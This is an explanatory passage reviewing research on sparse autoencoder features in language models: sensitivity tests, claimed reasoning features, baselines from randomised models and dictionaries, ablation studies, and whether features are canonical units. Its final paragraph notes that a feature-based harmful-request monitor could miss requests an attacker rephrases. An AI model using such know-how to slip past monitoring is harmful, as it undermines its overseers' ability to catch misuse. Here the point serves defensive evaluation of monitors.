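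| Same meaning, same word | "She cut the watermelon into slices" | Fires | Fires | Fires |
| Same meaning, other words | "She sliced the big green fruit and spat out its black seeds" | Fires | Silent | Fires |
| Same word, other meaning | "The band Watermelon split up in May" | Silent | Fires | Fires |
| Neither | "The bus was late again" | Silent | Silent | Often fires |

Real features are less tidy than this, and a feature that stored one particular passage might be silent on all four inputs.

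### Ten new texts for each feature

The sensitivity test by Tian and colleagues counts how often a feature fires on new texts resembling its examples. It mostly uses inputs like those in the first row. They ran each dictionary on two million tokens and collected each feature's ten strongest activating examples, plus five more sampled in proportion to strength. Each example had the activating token in the middle and ten tokens on either side. GPT-4.1-mini read the examples, with the activating tokens marked, and wrote ten new texts in a single reply, which gave more variety than ten separate requests.

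In early trials, adding an automatically generated description of the feature to the prompt made the new texts less likely to activate the feature, apparently because some descriptions were too general.

In the Gemma Scope dictionary with a million features, sensitivity and interpretability had a correlation of only 0.24. Some of the disagreement came from the interpretability score, since features with high sensitivity but low interpretability scores usually looked interpretable when the researchers read their examples.

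A low sensitivity score could also mean that GPT-4.1-mini had written unsuitable texts. To check, annotators compared 102 texts with features' activating examples, without knowing where each text came from. They rated 79% of the 62 generated texts that had failed to activate their feature as "indistinguishable" from the examples, and 83% of 24 real activating texts. The samples are small, so the four-point gap is uncertain by about 18 points either way. But the annotators called only one of the 62 failed texts unrelated, so unsuitable texts probably don't explain most of the failures.

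The annotators could miss context that the excerpts didn't show. For example, if a feature fires on a word only in forum posts, a 21-token excerpt may not show that the text came from a forum, so neither the language model nor the annotator would have any basis for preserving that property. Generated texts also failed more often when five or fewer tokens preceded the one expected to activate the feature, which was the case for about 30% of them.

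GPT-4.1-mini was also instructed to preserve whatever the examples had in common and to avoid new types of variation, so the new texts were likely to repeat the old wording. Tian and colleagues checked for copying and found that a new text and an example shared a run of five or more tokens in 3.1% of pairs, compared with 3.7% for pairs of real examples. This rules out wholesale copying of passages, but not repetition of a word or short phrase.

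Over-generic features can also pass this test. A feature that fired at random on 30% of tokens would fire at least once in 99.9% of 20-token texts, regardless of topic. A sensitivity score therefore means little for a dense feature unless the researcher also measures how often the feature fires on unrelated texts of the same length.

### What ten trials can show

Ten texts give only a rough estimate for any one feature. If a feature fires on none of them, the highest rate still compatible with this result at 95% confidence is the *p* that satisfies

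$$(1-p)^{10} = 0.05, \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/10} \approx 0.26 .$$

A feature that fires on 26% of suitable texts would miss ten in a row 5% of the time. By the same calculation, a feature that fires on all ten may have a true rate as low as 74%. Lowering the upper limit on the firing rate from 26% to 5% would take 59 misses in a row.

When a test covers many features, some will score low by chance. If all 1,347 features with high interpretability scores really fired on 80% of suitable texts, about 44 would still score 0.5 or lower, and probably none would score 0.2 or lower. In the actual test, 82 scored 0.5 or lower, including 23 that scored 0.2 or lower. Those 23 scores are very unlikely to be due to chance, but a single feature that scores 0.5 needs testing on more texts before anyone draws a conclusion about it.

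These calculations assume that the texts are independent. Ten texts that a model writes in one reply may all lack the same property, and would then count as little more than one trial. Asking several language models for texts, or giving one model different sets of examples, would help more than asking for a longer list.

### The features left out

Tian and colleagues tested only features that had at least 15 activating examples in two million tokens and still activated on at least 90% of their shortened examples. The second condition is reasonable because a feature that needs 50 tokens of context would fail on short new texts simply for lack of context. But only 2,061 of the 10,000 features sampled from the million-feature dictionary met both conditions.

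Features that store passages are likely to be excluded. A feature that responds to a rare passage won't fire 15 times in the sample, and one that responds to a particular point in a long licence may stop firing when most of the licence is removed. The study therefore can't show how common such features are.

In 112 smaller dictionaries, the condition on shortened examples removed about 36% of the features and raised the average sensitivity from 0.83 to 0.98, so the removed features must have averaged roughly 0.55. Some of them may represent concepts that take a long context to recognise, while others may store long strings, and testing on short texts doesn't distinguish the two.

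Among the features that remained, sensitivity fell as dictionaries got wider, averaging 0.92 to 0.94 in Gemma Scope dictionaries with 65,000 features and 0.85 to 0.87 in those with a million. The decline persisted after the researchers adjusted for how often features fire, and it appeared in all seven types of SAE they tested, including Matryoshka SAEs. At a given width, dictionaries with a higher L0 had higher sensitivity. The condition on shortened examples removed 51% of features at the smaller width and 79% at the larger, so the true decline may well be steeper.

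Feature absorption would produce the same decline, since a wider dictionary has more specific features that can take over from a general one. Low sensitivity alone is therefore not a sign of a lookup table. To distinguish the two, a researcher can take the texts that feature *i* missed and calculate how much of its direction the other active features supply:

$$\sum_{j \ne i} f_j(\mathbf{x})\;\mathbf{d}_j\cdot\mathbf{d}_i .$$

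With absorption, the sum should be about as large as feature *i*'s usual activation. In the artificial example with properties A and B, the feature for B fires at 1.42 in a direction halfway between the two, so it supplies 1.42 × 0.71, or about 1, of A. If the sum is close to zero, either the dictionary left the property out of its reconstruction or the language model did not represent the property in that text. A linear probe on the original activation can help determine which.

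Tian and colleagues also suggest using their method to test groups of features that might together cover a concept even though each one misses part of it.

### Reasoning or the words that go with it

Separating wording from meaning is harder for an abstract concept such as reasoning. Researchers often look for reasoning features by picking those whose activations differ most between worked solutions and other text. But worked solutions also contain more phrases like "wait" and "first, I need to". *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (ICML 2026) uses new inputs to test whether such features respond to the reasoning or to the phrases.

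The paper also gives a theoretical reason to expect features for the phrases. It describes the activation on a piece of reasoning as a cue, which always has the same direction, plus variation in content and style, which spreads over many directions. If the dictionary's directions are perpendicular, an L1 penalty with weight λ shrinks the component along each direction by λ/2 and sets components smaller than λ/2 to zero. For example, if the cue has strength 1, the variation has a total length of about 1 spread over 100 directions, and λ/2 = 0.2, the cue keeps a strength of 0.8. A typical component of the variation is only 0.1, so most components become zero and about 1% of the variation's squared length remains.

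This argument assumes that reasoning has no stable direction apart from the cue. If it had one, the penalty would preserve it just as easily. The researchers accept that the model is simplified and use it to motivate their experiments.

The experiments used 64-token pieces of reasoning text and ordinary web text. The researchers ranked features by Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, and generally kept the top 100 as candidates. They then inserted a few of each candidate's most activating tokens into ordinary text, typically three tokens in 64. They tried eight ways of inserting tokens or short phrases and classified each feature by its largest response.

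The study covers 22 combinations of model, layer, dataset and ranking method. It reports that 45% to 90% of candidates activated after the insertions, though earlier versions of the paper gave other figures. The 45% to 90% range matches the results for the 14 main combinations. Across all 22, the range is 43% to 96%.

Some of the responses counted as activation were weak, because the lowest threshold was a *d* of 0.2. For bell-shaped distributions, a text with inserted tokens would then produce a higher activation than an untouched text about 56% of the time, where 50% would mean no effect. Between 23% and 66% of candidates showed a large effect (a *d* of at least 0.8) in the main combinations, but only 1% to 8% did in the two older Gemma 2 models. Many candidates clearly depend on particular words, but the number varies widely between models.

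For example, at layer 22 of Gemma 3 12B with mathematics problems, mean activation was 417 on ordinary text, 550 after the insertions and 558 on reasoning text, so the insertions almost closed the gap. The median rose only from 26 to 69, compared with 144 on reasoning text, which closed about a third of the gap. Inserting unrelated tokens in the same places would show how much of the change comes from disturbing the text.

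Inserting a word into a text can show that the word is enough to activate a feature, but not that the feature represents only that word rather than a concept. A feature that represents chess could activate on "checkmate" in the middle of a recipe, because the word is good evidence that someone has brought up chess. Similarly, "wait" may lead a language model to predict a change of mind, and a feature for that prediction should activate.

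### Searching for counterexamples

Between 4% and 57% of the candidates in each combination didn't respond to inserted tokens. The researchers gave Gemini 3 Pro up to 20 of these unresponsive candidates per combination, along with their top tokens and examples. Gemini guessed what each feature detected and wrote two kinds of text to test the guess. Text with the suspected pattern but no reasoning counted as a false positive if the feature reached at least half its maximum activation on reasoning text. A paraphrase of reasoning that had activated the feature counted as a false negative if activation fell below 5% of that maximum. The search stopped after three false positives and three false negatives, or after ten rounds of five attempts at each.

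None of the 248 features tested in the main combinations qualified as a genuine reasoning feature. One feature in Gemma 3 4B, for example, fired on an explanation of how to multiply 63 by 400 in two steps. It also fired on instructions for wrapping china and ironing shirts that used words such as "separately" and "individually", but not on a paraphrase about arithmetic shortcuts.

Other counterexamples are more debatable. One feature fired on "I need to" and "I should" in a division problem, and Gemini's supposedly non-reasoning texts included someone working out which board goes at the bottom of a bookshelf, which is arguably practical reasoning. The paraphrases of the division problem also dropped the first-person planning, so a feature for planning one's next step could reasonably have failed to fire on them. Gemini both wrote the texts and gave the verdicts, and it would be useful to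 know whether human judges agreed, or whether a feature for an uncontroversial concept could pass the same test.

The search also can't measure how often a feature goes wrong. If a feature misfires on 10% of the non-reasoning texts and misses 10% of the paraphrases, a search that uses all 50 attempts of each kind has about a 79% chance of finding three false positives and three false negatives, so even a fairly good feature would usually fail. But three quarters of the searches whose length the researchers report ended within two rounds, or ten attempts of each kind. The same feature would fail that quickly only about 0.5% of the time, so most of the features must have much higher error rates on texts written to mislead them, though perhaps not on ordinary text.

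A simpler result supports the same conclusion. A feature for reasoning in general should rank highly on any reasoning dataset, but for the two Gemma 3 models, only 11 to 32 of the top 100 candidates from the mathematics problems were also in the top 100 from a dataset of general questions.

The researchers also steered Gemma 3 12B with three of its top candidates. Some benchmark scores changed considerably, although the abstract describes the changes as minimal. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, accuracy fell from 37.9% to 33.3%, 20.2% and 13.6%. The last figure is well below the 25% expected from guessing among four answers, so steering may have stopped the model from giving usable answers. The drop in accuracy is therefore weak evidence about whether the features represent reasoning.

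Their conclusion applies only to single features chosen by comparing activations. Reasoning could still involve many features at once, or features that respond to both a phrase and the reasoning around it.

### The case for reasoning features

The opposing case comes from Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*. They studied layer 19 of a Llama model with eight billion parameters, trained to reason like DeepSeek-R1, using an SAE with 65,536 features. They began with ten words that are much more common in DeepSeek-R1's reasoning than in standard solutions to the same problems, then scored each feature by

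$$\text{ReasonScore}_i = \frac{\mu_i^{R}}{\sum_j \mu_j^{R}}\,H_i^{\,0.7} - \frac{\mu_i^{\text{other}}}{\sum_j \mu_j^{\text{other}}} .$$

Here μᵢ with the superscript *R* is feature *i*'s average activation from two tokens before each of the ten words to three tokens after, and the other μᵢ is its average everywhere else. *H*ᵢ measures how evenly the feature responds to the ten words, from 0 for a single word to 1 for all of them equally. A feature that fires near only one word therefore can't get a positive score. However, the formula doesn't filter out a feature that stores the whole list, because its *H* would be 1.

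The researchers read examples for the 200 highest-scoring features and chose 46 that seemed to represent uncertainty, exploration or reflection. When they steered the model with each of these on 500 mathematics problems, 9 features raised accuracy by at least half a point, 29 made little difference or lowered it by up to two points, and 8 lowered it by up to four. They tested seven features further. The table shows three of these, with the average length of the model's output in thousands of tokens.

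| Feature | AIME 2024 | Length | MATH-500 | Length | GPQA | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 53.3% | 12.4 | 93.2% | 3.9 | 50.0% | 7.9 |
| 4395 | 56.7% | 14.7 | 95.4% | 4.1 | 52.0% | 8.5 |
| 16778 | 56.7% | 14.1 | 94.0% | 4.7 | 51.0% | 9.0 |
| 61104 | 66.7% | 12.0 | 95.0% | 3.6 | 53.0% | 7.5 |

The abstract reports that steering improved performance by 2.2% and made the reasoning 20.5% longer. These figures come from different features, 4395 for accuracy and 16778 for length. The best result on AIME, a mathematics competition, came from feature 61104, which made the output slightly shorter. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so that result means 20 correct answers instead of 16.

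Even a reliable improvement in benchmark scores would not show that a feature represents reasoning. A feature for "wait" could make the model write "wait" more often, and the model might then check its work because it had just written that word. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* cites earlier work in which simple changes to the wording of a model's output substantially improved scores on the same kinds of benchmark.

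Galichin and colleagues also report that these features appear only after reasoning training. That finding is harder to explain if the features only detect words, since the base model must represent those words too. But reasoning training may change what the words predict, and so create new features for them. Other researchers treat the question as settled. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026), a study of how models learn from problems with checkable answers, describes ReasonScore as providing "direct evidence" that sparse features can expose internal reasoning mechanisms.

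The ICML study used the same model, layer and SAE in two of its combinations. Inserted tokens had at least a small effect on 77% of the candidates from mathematics problems and 59% of those from general questions. Gemini tested 40 remaining features, and none passed. But the study chose its candidates by Cohen's *d*, not ReasonScore, so its results don't directly refute the claims about the 46 features. A more direct test would use passages in which the model doubts or revises an answer without using any of the ten words, and passages that contain the words but no doubt or revision.

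## Are learned features meaningful concepts?

To call a feature one of a model's concepts is to say more than that it fires on the right inputs. The full claim needs an argument with four premises:

1. The inputs that activate the feature fit one description.
2. The feature fires wherever that description applies.
3. The fit between the feature and the description would not arise without what the model learned in training.
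4. The model uses the feature to compute its output.

If all four hold, it is reasonable to conclude that the feature is a concept of the model.

Over-generic features violate the first premise. Lookup-table features usually satisfy it but violate the second, as do features with gaps caused by absorption. A token feature can satisfy both if its label is just the word, but it may still violate the third, because dictionaries for randomised models also contain token features. A datapoint feature that only the dictionary has memorised violates the fourth, because the layer computes the same output another way.

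A high interpretability score mainly supports the first premise. Suppose that 1% of texts are about maritime law, and that a feature fires on a tenth of those texts and no others. A judge given the label "maritime law" has to separate 50 texts on which the feature fires from 50 random texts on which it doesn't. Fewer than 1% of the texts on which it doesn't fire are about maritime law, so the random 50 will usually contain none. A perfect judge would average about 99.5% accuracy, even though the feature misses 90% of the texts about maritime law. The score also doesn't show whether an untrained model would give the same result, or what removing the feature would do.

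### Dictionaries for untrained models

One way to test the third premise is to remove what the model learned and train a dictionary on what is left. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, did this with Pythia language models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared dictionaries for five versions of each model:

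- the ordinary trained model
- the model at the start of training, with its original random weights
- the trained model with every weight replaced by random noise of the same mean and variance
- the same, but with the trained token embeddings left in place
- a control, in which the trained model received a new random vector each time a token occurred, so that "dog" never had the same embedding twice

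Each dictionary had 64 times as many features as the activation had dimensions, with 32 active per token. A language model labelled 100 random features from each dictionary and then took the fuzzing and detection tests. For the largest Pythia model, the fuzzing results for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the results for the control were close to chance.

This seems to conflict with Bricken and colleagues' one-layer experiment, in which the scores did separate trained from random weights. Heap and colleagues also found lower scores for randomised versions of their smallest models, but the gap narrowed as the models grew. Their dictionaries grew too, and wider dictionaries have more room for features specific to single words, which are easy to label, so width could explain part of the narrowing.

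The control suggests that the good scores come from consistent embeddings. In a randomised network with consistent embeddings, every occurrence of "papers" starts as the same vector, and the random layers keep it distinguishable from other words. Multiplying by a random matrix doesn't destroy sparse structure. If an activation is a sparse sum *D***z**, where the columns of *D* are directions and **z** gives their strengths, a matrix *W* turns it into (*WD*)**z**, which has the same strengths along new directions. In small simulations, random layers with a nonlinear step even seemed to make their inputs easier to encode sparsely. Heap and colleagues leave open whether the networks mainly preserve sparse structure or create it.

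Their examples also show how a label can make a token feature look like a concept. In the untrained 6.9-billion-parameter model, one feature is labelled as written documents, such as academic papers and court documents. Its three strongest examples all contain the word "papers", but one is about abrasive papers for sanding. A feature from a fully randomised version fires on "Stark" in the name of a town, a lighting company and a comic-book hero, but its label is about people or entities with authority over something.

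The average scores did not reflect a difference between the trained model's dictionary and those of the randomised versions. Heap and colleagues measured the token entropy of each feature's strongest examples, which is low if one token accounts for most of the activation. Entropy rose from early layers to later ones in the trained model but tended to stay low in the randomised versions. The randomised features also generally became harder to label as their entropy increased. Only the trained model had a clear group of features that fired on many different tokens and still matched their labels.

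Those features are the best candidates for learned concepts. High entropy isn't enough, since the control's features also had consistently high entropy but made no sense. Low entropy doesn't prove that the model learned nothing about a word, either. A trained model may well use a feature for "papers" that a dictionary would also have found in the untrained model, so evidence that such a feature is a learned concept has to come from its effects.

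The paper's original title, *Sparse autoencoders can interpret randomly initialized transformers*, made a claim about the dictionaries, whereas the new one is about the metrics. The evidence fits the new title better. Heap and colleagues explicitly do not claim that dictionaries for trained models find nothing extra. They used one family of models and one text collection, and repeated the experiment with several random seeds only for the smallest model. Another result does support their doubts about the interpretability scores. On the one-billion-parameter model, a far smaller dictionary with only four active features per token reconstructed activations much worse but scored similarly.

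### Dictionaries with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model trained and randomised parts of the dictionary instead. Their main experiments used layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and dictionaries of 73,728 features. They compared fully trained dictionaries with three baselines:

- **Frozen decoder:** every feature's direction stays at its random starting value, and only the rest of the dictionary learns.
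- **Soft-frozen decoder:** directions can change, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting value.
- **Frozen encoder:** the weights that determine what each feature responds to stay random, while thresholds and directions learn.

The soft-frozen baseline came close to full training on most tests. Using its labels, a language model sorted activating from non-activating texts with 88% accuracy, compared with 90% for full training. At an L0 of 160, a fully trained JumpReLU dictionary explained 85% of the variance in the activations and a soft-frozen one explained 79%. The soft-frozen dictionary therefore left two fifths more variance unexplained (21% compared with 15%).

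The fully frozen baselines reconstructed much less, 58% with a frozen decoder and 60% with a frozen encoder. They did better at probing, which involves choosing the single feature that best separates, say, positive from negative reviews and training a simple classifier on it. At an L0 of 225, the frozen decoder matched full training at 0.70 and the frozen encoder scored 0.65, compared with 0.50 for guessing. Korznikov and colleagues point out that with tens of thousands of features, almost any concept will correlate with some of them.

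They also tested editing with RAVEL, a benchmark that transfers feature values from one prompt to another. A good edit makes the model place Paris in Japan but still say that people there speak French. Full training scored about 0.72 to 0.74 at the higher L0 values, the frozen decoder 0.57 to 0.62, and the soft-frozen decoder up to 0.78.

According to the abstract, the baselines match full training, but most of the close matches come from the soft-frozen decoder, which is not very random. Each direction must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its starting value, so it can turn by up to 37 degrees. A direction that started perpendicular to a useful one could therefore reach a similarity of 0.6 to it. The encoder can also learn when each feature should fire. Korznikov and colleagues chose this baseline because they had noticed that ordinary training leaves many directions near their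 starting values, so its success may partly show how little directions need to move during training.

Only the frozen encoder prevents training from determining what a feature responds to, and it did far worse on labels. About 30% of its features scored above 0.7, while the average score with full training was 0.90. Still, 30% is surprisingly high for features that respond to random directions.

These experiments show that a feature can pass a label test with a nearly random direction, because the test depends only on when the feature fires. A feature affects the rest of the model through its direction, which is what it adds to the activation, so a good label is little evidence of what that effect could be. The experiments don't show that features would fit their labels without what the model learned, because the language model had its trained weights throughout.

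Korznikov and colleagues also tested dictionaries on artificial activations built from known properties. They placed 3,200 properties in 100 dimensions, with 20 present on average, and gave each SAE the correct width and L0. When all the properties were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. The other three types of SAE explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the properties. One of these, BatchTopK, which applies the TopK limit across a batch of inputs instead of to each one, recovered 3 of the 3,200. When some properties were much rarer than others, all four types explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the properties and the others 7% to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common.

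Their claim that realistic data would only be harder isn't obvious, because the active properties in their artificial data interfere with each other a lot. If 20 other properties of strength 1 are active in random directions in 100 dimensions, their combined interference along any one direction is typically about √(20/100), or 0.45. For 160 properties in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, it would be about 0.26. But real properties are also correlated, which makes recovery harder, so we can't use the artificial recovery rates to estimate how many of Gemma's properties a dictionary finds. The artificial results do show that a dictionary can reconstruct activations well while finding hardly any of the underlying properties.

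Korznikov and colleagues present their work as a criticism of current evaluations rather than of SAEs themselves. They suggest that a new type of dictionary should beat the baselines by a wide margin before anyone treats its scores as evidence of real features.

### A network that draws animals

Even a feature that passes every test so far might not be something the model uses. Imagine a network that draws whatever animal someone types. Its first thirty layers reduce the request to fifty numbers, such as size, furriness and tail length. The next thirty layers draw the animal from those numbers, using only geometry.

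An SAE trained on the later layers using requests for thousands of animals would probably learn features for "giraffe" and "elephant". A wider one might add "fat giraffe". These features would have good labels and fire on every request for the right animal. They would also pass the comparison with an untrained network, which wouldn't have the fifty numbers. But the drawing layers don't represent giraffes as a category. If someone set the fifty numbers to suit a unicorn, the network would draw one even if it had never seen a unicorn in training, while a dictionary of familiar animals would have no feature for it.

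If a model represents animals by variables such as size and furriness, a dictionary with one feature per animal would be a lookup table for those variables, even though "giraffe" is a good concept for people. Sparsity encourages this because one animal feature can replace fifty active ones. Features for size and furriness would be active for every animal, so they would look dense and hard to label, while the misleading animal features would look clean. Judging a dictionary by how rarely its features activate and how easy they are to interpret could therefore favour the wrong one. This is one reason it matters that some dense features in real models have identifiable roles.

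A language model does thousands of different things, but only a few at a time, so most of the variables for all its tasks would be irrelevant to any one input. The underlying variables may therefore be sparse across tasks, even if they are dense within one. A dictionary's limited width also discourages long lists of special cases. A dictionary with 262,000 features has room for about 5,200 tasks if each takes 50 features, but only 262 if each takes 1,000.

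Given that reply, the animal network is a poor model of a whole language model, but the same problem could still occur within a task. Fifty active variables would take up most or all of the 30 to 60 active features per token that Google recommends for its Gemma 3 dictionaries. The sparsity limit would still favour a few animal features over fifty variables, and wider dictionaries have more room for animal features.

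Removing a feature doesn't show whether it is a meaningful concept either. Deleting "giraffe" from the activation would ruin drawings of giraffes, because the feature's direction carries the right size, neck and tail values together. This would show that later layers use the information, but not how they divide it up. To find that out, a researcher would have to change one part of the direction, such as neck length, and see whether the change has the same effect on other animals.

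### What happens when features are removed

Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, measured how features affect the output of Gemma 2 2B. They used three types of SAE with about 65,000 features at layer 12, and began with four tasks that depend on instructions or examples in the prompt: copying a word from an earlier random sequence, assigning labels to random words, applying rules about invented categories, and translating single words. For each task, they chose features that were active on at least 90% of the prompts the model answered correctly, with a similar requirement across prompt templates. This excluded features tied to particular words in a few prompts.

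They then removed all the chosen features for a task at the last token of the prompt. As a control, they removed the same number of other features with similar activation frequency and strength, and repeated this 20 times. The table gives the results for the TopK dictionary. Accuracy before any removal was 100%, because the test used only prompts the model had answered correctly.

| Task | Features removed | Accuracy after removal | Average accuracy in controls |
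|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | 5 | 65.1% | 95.7% |
| Labels for random words | 9 | 18.4% | 93.6% |
| Invented rules | 22 | 47.1% | 95.7% |
| Translation | 14 | 72.9% | 98.2% |

The chosen features mattered more than the controls in all 12 combinations of task and dictionary, although the difference was sometimes small. For example, in the ReLU dictionary, removing the copying features left accuracy at 95.7%, compared with 98.3% in the controls. These results are good evidence that the model's answers depend on the information these groups of features carry. The evidence would be stronger if the comparison included a dictionary with frozen random directions, since such dictionaries did fairly well at editing.

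Hoang and colleagues next asked whether removing a single feature has the same effect each time. In context *i*, let **Δ**ᵢ be the change in the scores of all possible next tokens when the feature is removed from the reconstruction. Their simplest measure is the average agreement between the effects in *n* contexts:

$$C = \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i \ne k}\cos(\mathbf{\Delta}_i, \mathbf{\Delta}_k).$$

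If removing a feature always lowers the score of "France" and changes nothing else, *C* is 1. If removing it lowers the score of a different word in each context, such as "apple" in one and "car" in the next, *C* is 0. They also looked for looser patterns, such as effects that vary along only a few directions.

Hoang and colleagues selected features 239 times across all the prompt-based tasks and dictionaries. Only three of these selections had one consistent direction of effect, and another three had effects confined to a few directions. Most of the rest had no geometry that the method could define, and 74 had diffuse effects.

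They made the same measurements for features that help change a city's country in RAVEL. Of the 10,632 features with enough data, 25 (about 0.2%) had one consistent direction. Looser low-dimensional patterns were more common, at 14% in the ReLU dictionary, 36% in the TopK one and 30% in the Matryoshka one. The selection method is designed to select a small set of features, but it selected 12,900 from the ReLU dictionary, nearly a fifth of the total, so the dictionary has no single entry for "the country this city is in".

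A feature can have a consistent role even if its effect varies between contexts. For example, a feature that helps the model copy an earlier word should promote "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another. Hoang and colleagues call such features pointer-like, by analogy with a computer variable that stores the location of a value instead of the value. But an over-generic feature with no coherent role would also have scattered effects. Telling the two kinds of feature apart requires a rule that predicts the effect in a new context, and the context-binding features still lack such a rule.

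The study used one layer of one small model, highly structured prompts and at most 64 contexts per feature. Within those limits, it supports a modest version of the fourth premise, that some features carry information the model needs. The stronger version, that later layers treat each feature as a separate unit, remains unproven because the animal network would pass the same kind of test. Mechanistic faithfulness raises the same problem for transcoders, which can produce the right outputs through a different mechanism from the model's.

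### Features as suggestions

Some uses of dictionaries need much less. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that SAEs are especially good at discovering concepts that a researcher couldn't have named in advance, even if they are less good at acting on known ones. The discovered concepts can be familiar ones. For example, a researcher may understand surprise without having guessed that surprising headlines get more clicks.

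The distinction is meant to explain the mixed results of SAEs. Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) ran 113 classification tasks and found that classifiers trained on SAE features didn't beat classifiers trained on the original activations. Wu and colleagues (2025) found that prompting and fine-tuning worked better than SAE features for making a model write about a chosen concept. In both cases the researchers already knew which concept they wanted. Peng and colleagues note that a reconstruction can't contain more information about a text than the original activation, so a disadvantage in detection is unsurprising.

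Their main example of success is a method by Movva and colleagues (2025) for finding out what makes people click on headlines. The method trains an SAE on text embeddings, picks the features that best predict clicks, and has a language model label them. Each label becomes a hypothesis, for example that headlines about protests get more clicks. Researchers can then mark which headlines are about protests and test whether those get more clicks, without using the feature again.

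This step lets the method work even with lookup-table features. Suppose that 500 of 10,000 headlines are about protests, but the feature fires only on the 50 that contain the word "protest". If the label is "protests", the final test compares all 500 with the other 9,500. The feature missed 90% of the protest headlines but still led to the right hypothesis to test. It also doesn't matter whether the embedding model uses the feature, because the hypothesis is about readers.

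But checking the labels doesn't recover missed hypotheses. An over-generic feature might mix one topic that attracts clicks with another that puts readers off. If the two effects cancel out, the method won't select the feature, and neither topic will become a hypothesis. A very narrow feature may fire too rarely to predict anything. The final test should also use new headlines, because among thousands of features, some will predict clicks in one sample by luck.

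Peng and colleagues also count research on how language models work as discovery. They cite an experiment by Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, in which a model had to complete a rhyming couplet. A feature for "rabbit" was active after the first line, which suggested that the model had planned its rhyme before writing the second. Here the hypothesis is about the model, so marking texts can't confirm it. Peng and colleagues say it is easy to check whether a proposed addition feature is active during addition, but a feature can be active without the model using it. The rabbit example is more convincing because Lindsey and colleagues followed it up with interventions.

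The position is therefore strongest when the pattern is in the data, where people can check it. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that someone could accept their distinction and still think the most important problems, such as steering, involve known concepts. They also don't rule out that SAEs will become competitive on those problems, and cite some recent positive results.

### No single list of features

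A more ambitious hope was that a wide enough dictionary would reveal the model's own list of concepts. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, call a set of units canonical if it is unique (there is only one such set), complete (it leaves nothing out) and atomic (its units don't break down into smaller parts).

Their evidence against completeness is the stitching experiment, in which adding features from a wider dictionary to a narrower one reduced the narrower one's reconstruction error. They also found evidence against atomicity, since some features in wider dictionaries closely resembled several features in a narrower one, as if each were a combination of them.

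Leask and colleagues illustrate this with coloured shapes. With three colours and three shapes, a dictionary can have six features and use two at a time, such as "blue" and "square", or it can have one feature for each of the nine combinations. Sparsity favours the combinations, even if the model represents colour and shape separately. Every feature in either dictionary could have a perfect label and perfect sensitivity, so only evidence about how the model processes colour and shape could show which dictionary describes it better.

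To look for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, a meta-SAE, on the 49,152 feature directions of a GPT-2 dictionary. The meta-SAE had 2,304 entries and used about four to reconstruct each direction. For a feature about Albert Einstein, the entries included ones for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy and words starting with a capital E. A feature for the Android operating system broke down into entries for mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities. Given descriptions of a feature's entries, GPT-4o-mini picked the original feature from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

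The meta-SAE's entries also resembled the features of an ordinary dictionary of similar width. When the researchers replaced the meta-SAE's directions with the closest ones from an ordinary dictionary and retrained the meta-SAE's encoder, reconstruction got only slightly worse. Features in wide dictionaries therefore overlap systematically with combinations of features in narrow ones.

But the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions. The remaining 45% may include whatever distinguishes Einstein from other famous German-speaking scientists. Even a perfect breakdown wouldn't show that the model combines these parts when it processes Einstein's name.

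A concept also doesn't have to be atomic. "Bachelor" is a concept although it combines being unmarried and being a man. Someone can accept all of Leask and colleagues' results and still hold that the Einstein feature represents Einstein, but the results make it hard to maintain that a dictionary of one particular width gives the correct list of concepts. Leask and colleagues are unsure whether canonical units exist, and they recommend trying several widths and choosing the one that suits the task. They studied only two language models and no very large dictionaries, so they haven't excluded convergence at greater widths, although the pressure for sparsity would still favour combinations there.

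### How many bad features each claim can tolerate

Over-generic and lookup-table features do different amounts of damage to these claims.

| Claim | What it needs | Effect of some bad features |
|---|---|---|
| One named feature is a concept of the model | All four premises for that feature | None, if the named feature passes its own tests |
| A set of active features explains an output | All four premises for each feature in the explanation | One bad feature can make the explanation wrong |
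| A silent feature means that a concept is absent | High sensitivity on the kind of input in question | One lookup-table feature is enough to mislead |
| Features suggest patterns in data | Labels that people can check without the features | Wasted checks and missed patterns |
| A dictionary gives the model's canonical units | A unique, complete and atomic set | The claim is in doubt even if every feature has a good label |

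A claim about one feature is the easiest to defend, because it hardly depends on the quality of the rest of the dictionary. The Golden Gate Bridge feature, for example, does well on the first premise. Its sensitivity is less certain, and steering can't show that the model normally uses it as a unit, but a feature for "of the" in the same dictionary doesn't count against it.

Explanations that involve many features are much more likely to include a misleading one. If 5% of the features that appear in explanations are misleading, and they occur independently, an explanation with 20 features has only a 36% chance of avoiding them all. The relevant percentage depends on how often misleading features appear in explanations, not on their share of the dictionary. A few dense ones can appear in a large share of explanations, while thousands of features for rare phrases may never appear in any.

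Claims that a concept is absent depend almost entirely on the premise that its feature fires whenever the concept is present. Suppose a company monitors its model with a feature for harmful requests that fires on 80% of them. If 1% of requests are harmful, the feature misses a harmful request about once in every 500 requests. The 80% might also be an average that hides differences between familiar and unfamiliar wordings. A lookup-table feature could catch nearly every request worded like its examples but miss nearly every one that an attacker had rephrased, so the company would need to measure sensitivity specifically on rephrased requests.
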